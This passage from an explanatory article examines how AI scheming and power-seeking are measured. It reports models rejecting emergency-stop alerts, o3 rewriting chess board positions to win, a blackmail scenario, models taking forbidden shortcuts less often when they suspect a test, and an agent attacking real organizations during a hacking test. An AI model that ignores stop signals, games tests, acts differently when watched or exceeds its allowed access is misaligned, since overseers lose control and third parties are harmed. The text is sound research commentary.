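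Azarm and colleagues ran into a similar ambiguity. During some runs, they sent the agent a security alert telling it to abandon its task, with a code it had been instructed to expect. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts as attempts to trick it, because they arrived as ordinary user messages. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and asked for a signed message instead. The researchers recorded these refusals separately and left them out of their power-seeking scores. The models may have been trying to follow good security practice, since system administrators should be suspicious of unexpected orders, but an emergency stop is not much use if the agent can decide that it is fake.

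### What chimpanzees have to do with it

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers collected such moments without working out how often they would happen by chance. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace documented every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange, and that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it.

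The critics see four of the same weaknesses in the research on AI: it relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in exaggerated terms. For example, one study of models that cheat at chess counted some unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, although they may simply have been bad moves. The same study found that o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which is much harder to dismiss.

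Summerfield and colleagues also object to scenarios that leave a model few alternatives. The original blackmail story ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, as the researchers who wrote it acknowledged. Summerfield and colleagues argue that such a story can show that a model is able to produce blackmail, but provides little evidence of how often one would do so in ordinary use.

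This critique is right about frequency, but contrived situations are still worth testing. Real agents sometimes face tasks with no legitimate solution, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and a test limited to everyday work would miss them. The two benchmarks from 2026 also address part of the critique. *Instrumental Choices* has matched versions that could have shown that usefulness made no difference, and *SysAdmin* has a positive control. They help less with the theoretical problem, because neither shows that minor rule-breaking and a serious bid for control have a common cause.

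### When a model suspects a test

Good controls don't help much if the model behaves differently because it has noticed the experiment. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 1% of the runs where it suspects a test and in 20% of the others. If it suspects a test in 95% of the runs in a laboratory, the measured rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 2%

If it suspects a test in only 10% of its real work, the rate there is

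0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 20% ≈ 18%

These numbers are invented, but they show how a test could make a behavior look nine times rarer than it is in real use. A model that does well in a test may behave well in general, or only when it suspects it is being tested. It may also become harder to tell which is true. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

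*Instrumental Choices* searched 1,680 transcripts for explicit suspicion of being tested and found 11 clear cases. The agent stayed within the rules in ten of them. In one blocked task, Gemini 3.1 Pro said that breaking the policy would mean failing an alignment test. The search could find only suspicions that the models put into readable text, and newer models seem more alert to signs of a test.

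A more direct approach is to change what the model believes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The share of runs with a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% compared with 53%). The blogger calls the result very tentative. It covers a single environment, and peralice tried only the most "telling" of the prompt changes described in an earlier post. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that a model's covert behavior increased when researchers removed its written reasoning about being tested.

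Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse on safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. The results above suggest the opposite, that models behave better when they suspect a test and that tests therefore understate the danger. Telling a model that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it what the evaluation was for improved its results if the description was correct and harmed them if it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may push past a warning it would otherwise have respected.

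A model can also lose a reason for restraint if it believes that nothing is real. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people and organizations during a hacking test run by UK AISI, which had left the agent's internet access on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so a mistaken belief can't fully explain the attacks. Knowing that an action was harmful did not reliably stop the model. Gemma 2 similarly failed to act reliably on what it knew about which button to press.

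Suspicion of being tested can make a behavior more or less common, so counting how often a model is suspicious does not tell a developer how to correct the behavior's measured rate. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this criticism of Anthropic's reporting on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and reported that treating the situation as a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. It gave little indication of whether this made the choices better or worse. Building tests from real use can partly address the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes an OpenAI method that starts from actual conversations with identifying details removed, which should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested.

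### Why a low rate can still matter

Even a perfectly measured rate of 1% would not mean that the behavior is rare in practice. If a model uses a forbidden shortcut in 1% of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one case in 1,000 runs is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

A rate of zero in a test is less reassuring than it seems, because the tests are small. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each had no cases in 168 runs of *Instrumental Choices*. A model with a true rate of 1.8% would get the same result about 5% of the time, even if every run were independent and equally likely to produce a case.

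Real runs are often not independent. Suppose a model takes the shortcut whenever a certain approval tool is broken and never otherwise, and the tool is broken one day in a hundred. The long-run rate is still 1%. But on any given day with 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one case is 1%, whereas it would be nearly 100% if the runs were independent. On a day when the tool is broken, there are 1,000 cases. Agents that can pass strategies to one another may produce similar clusters.

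The measured rate of a behavior also depends on how many of the counted runs gave the model an opportunity for it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The search found four, and no others as serious. That is less than one in 100 million, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do this. In UK AISI's hacking test, which did provide the opportunity, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Neither rate is a good estimate for the other setting, so a company assessing its own risk has to consider which setting its agents' work resembles.

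Even when 1,000 runs produce at least one case, that case may do little harm. Most of the cases in *Instrumental Choices* resemble the transfer of 500 credits, which a finance department could notice and reverse. If cases occur in 1% of runs and one case in a thousand does serious harm, then 1,000 runs carry about a 1% chance of a serious case, and a million runs would produce ten on average. The fraction of cases that do serious harm depends heavily on what the agent has access to and how quickly someone can stop it. The benchmarks can't be used to estimate that fraction, because nothing the agents did in their sandboxes could hurt anyone.
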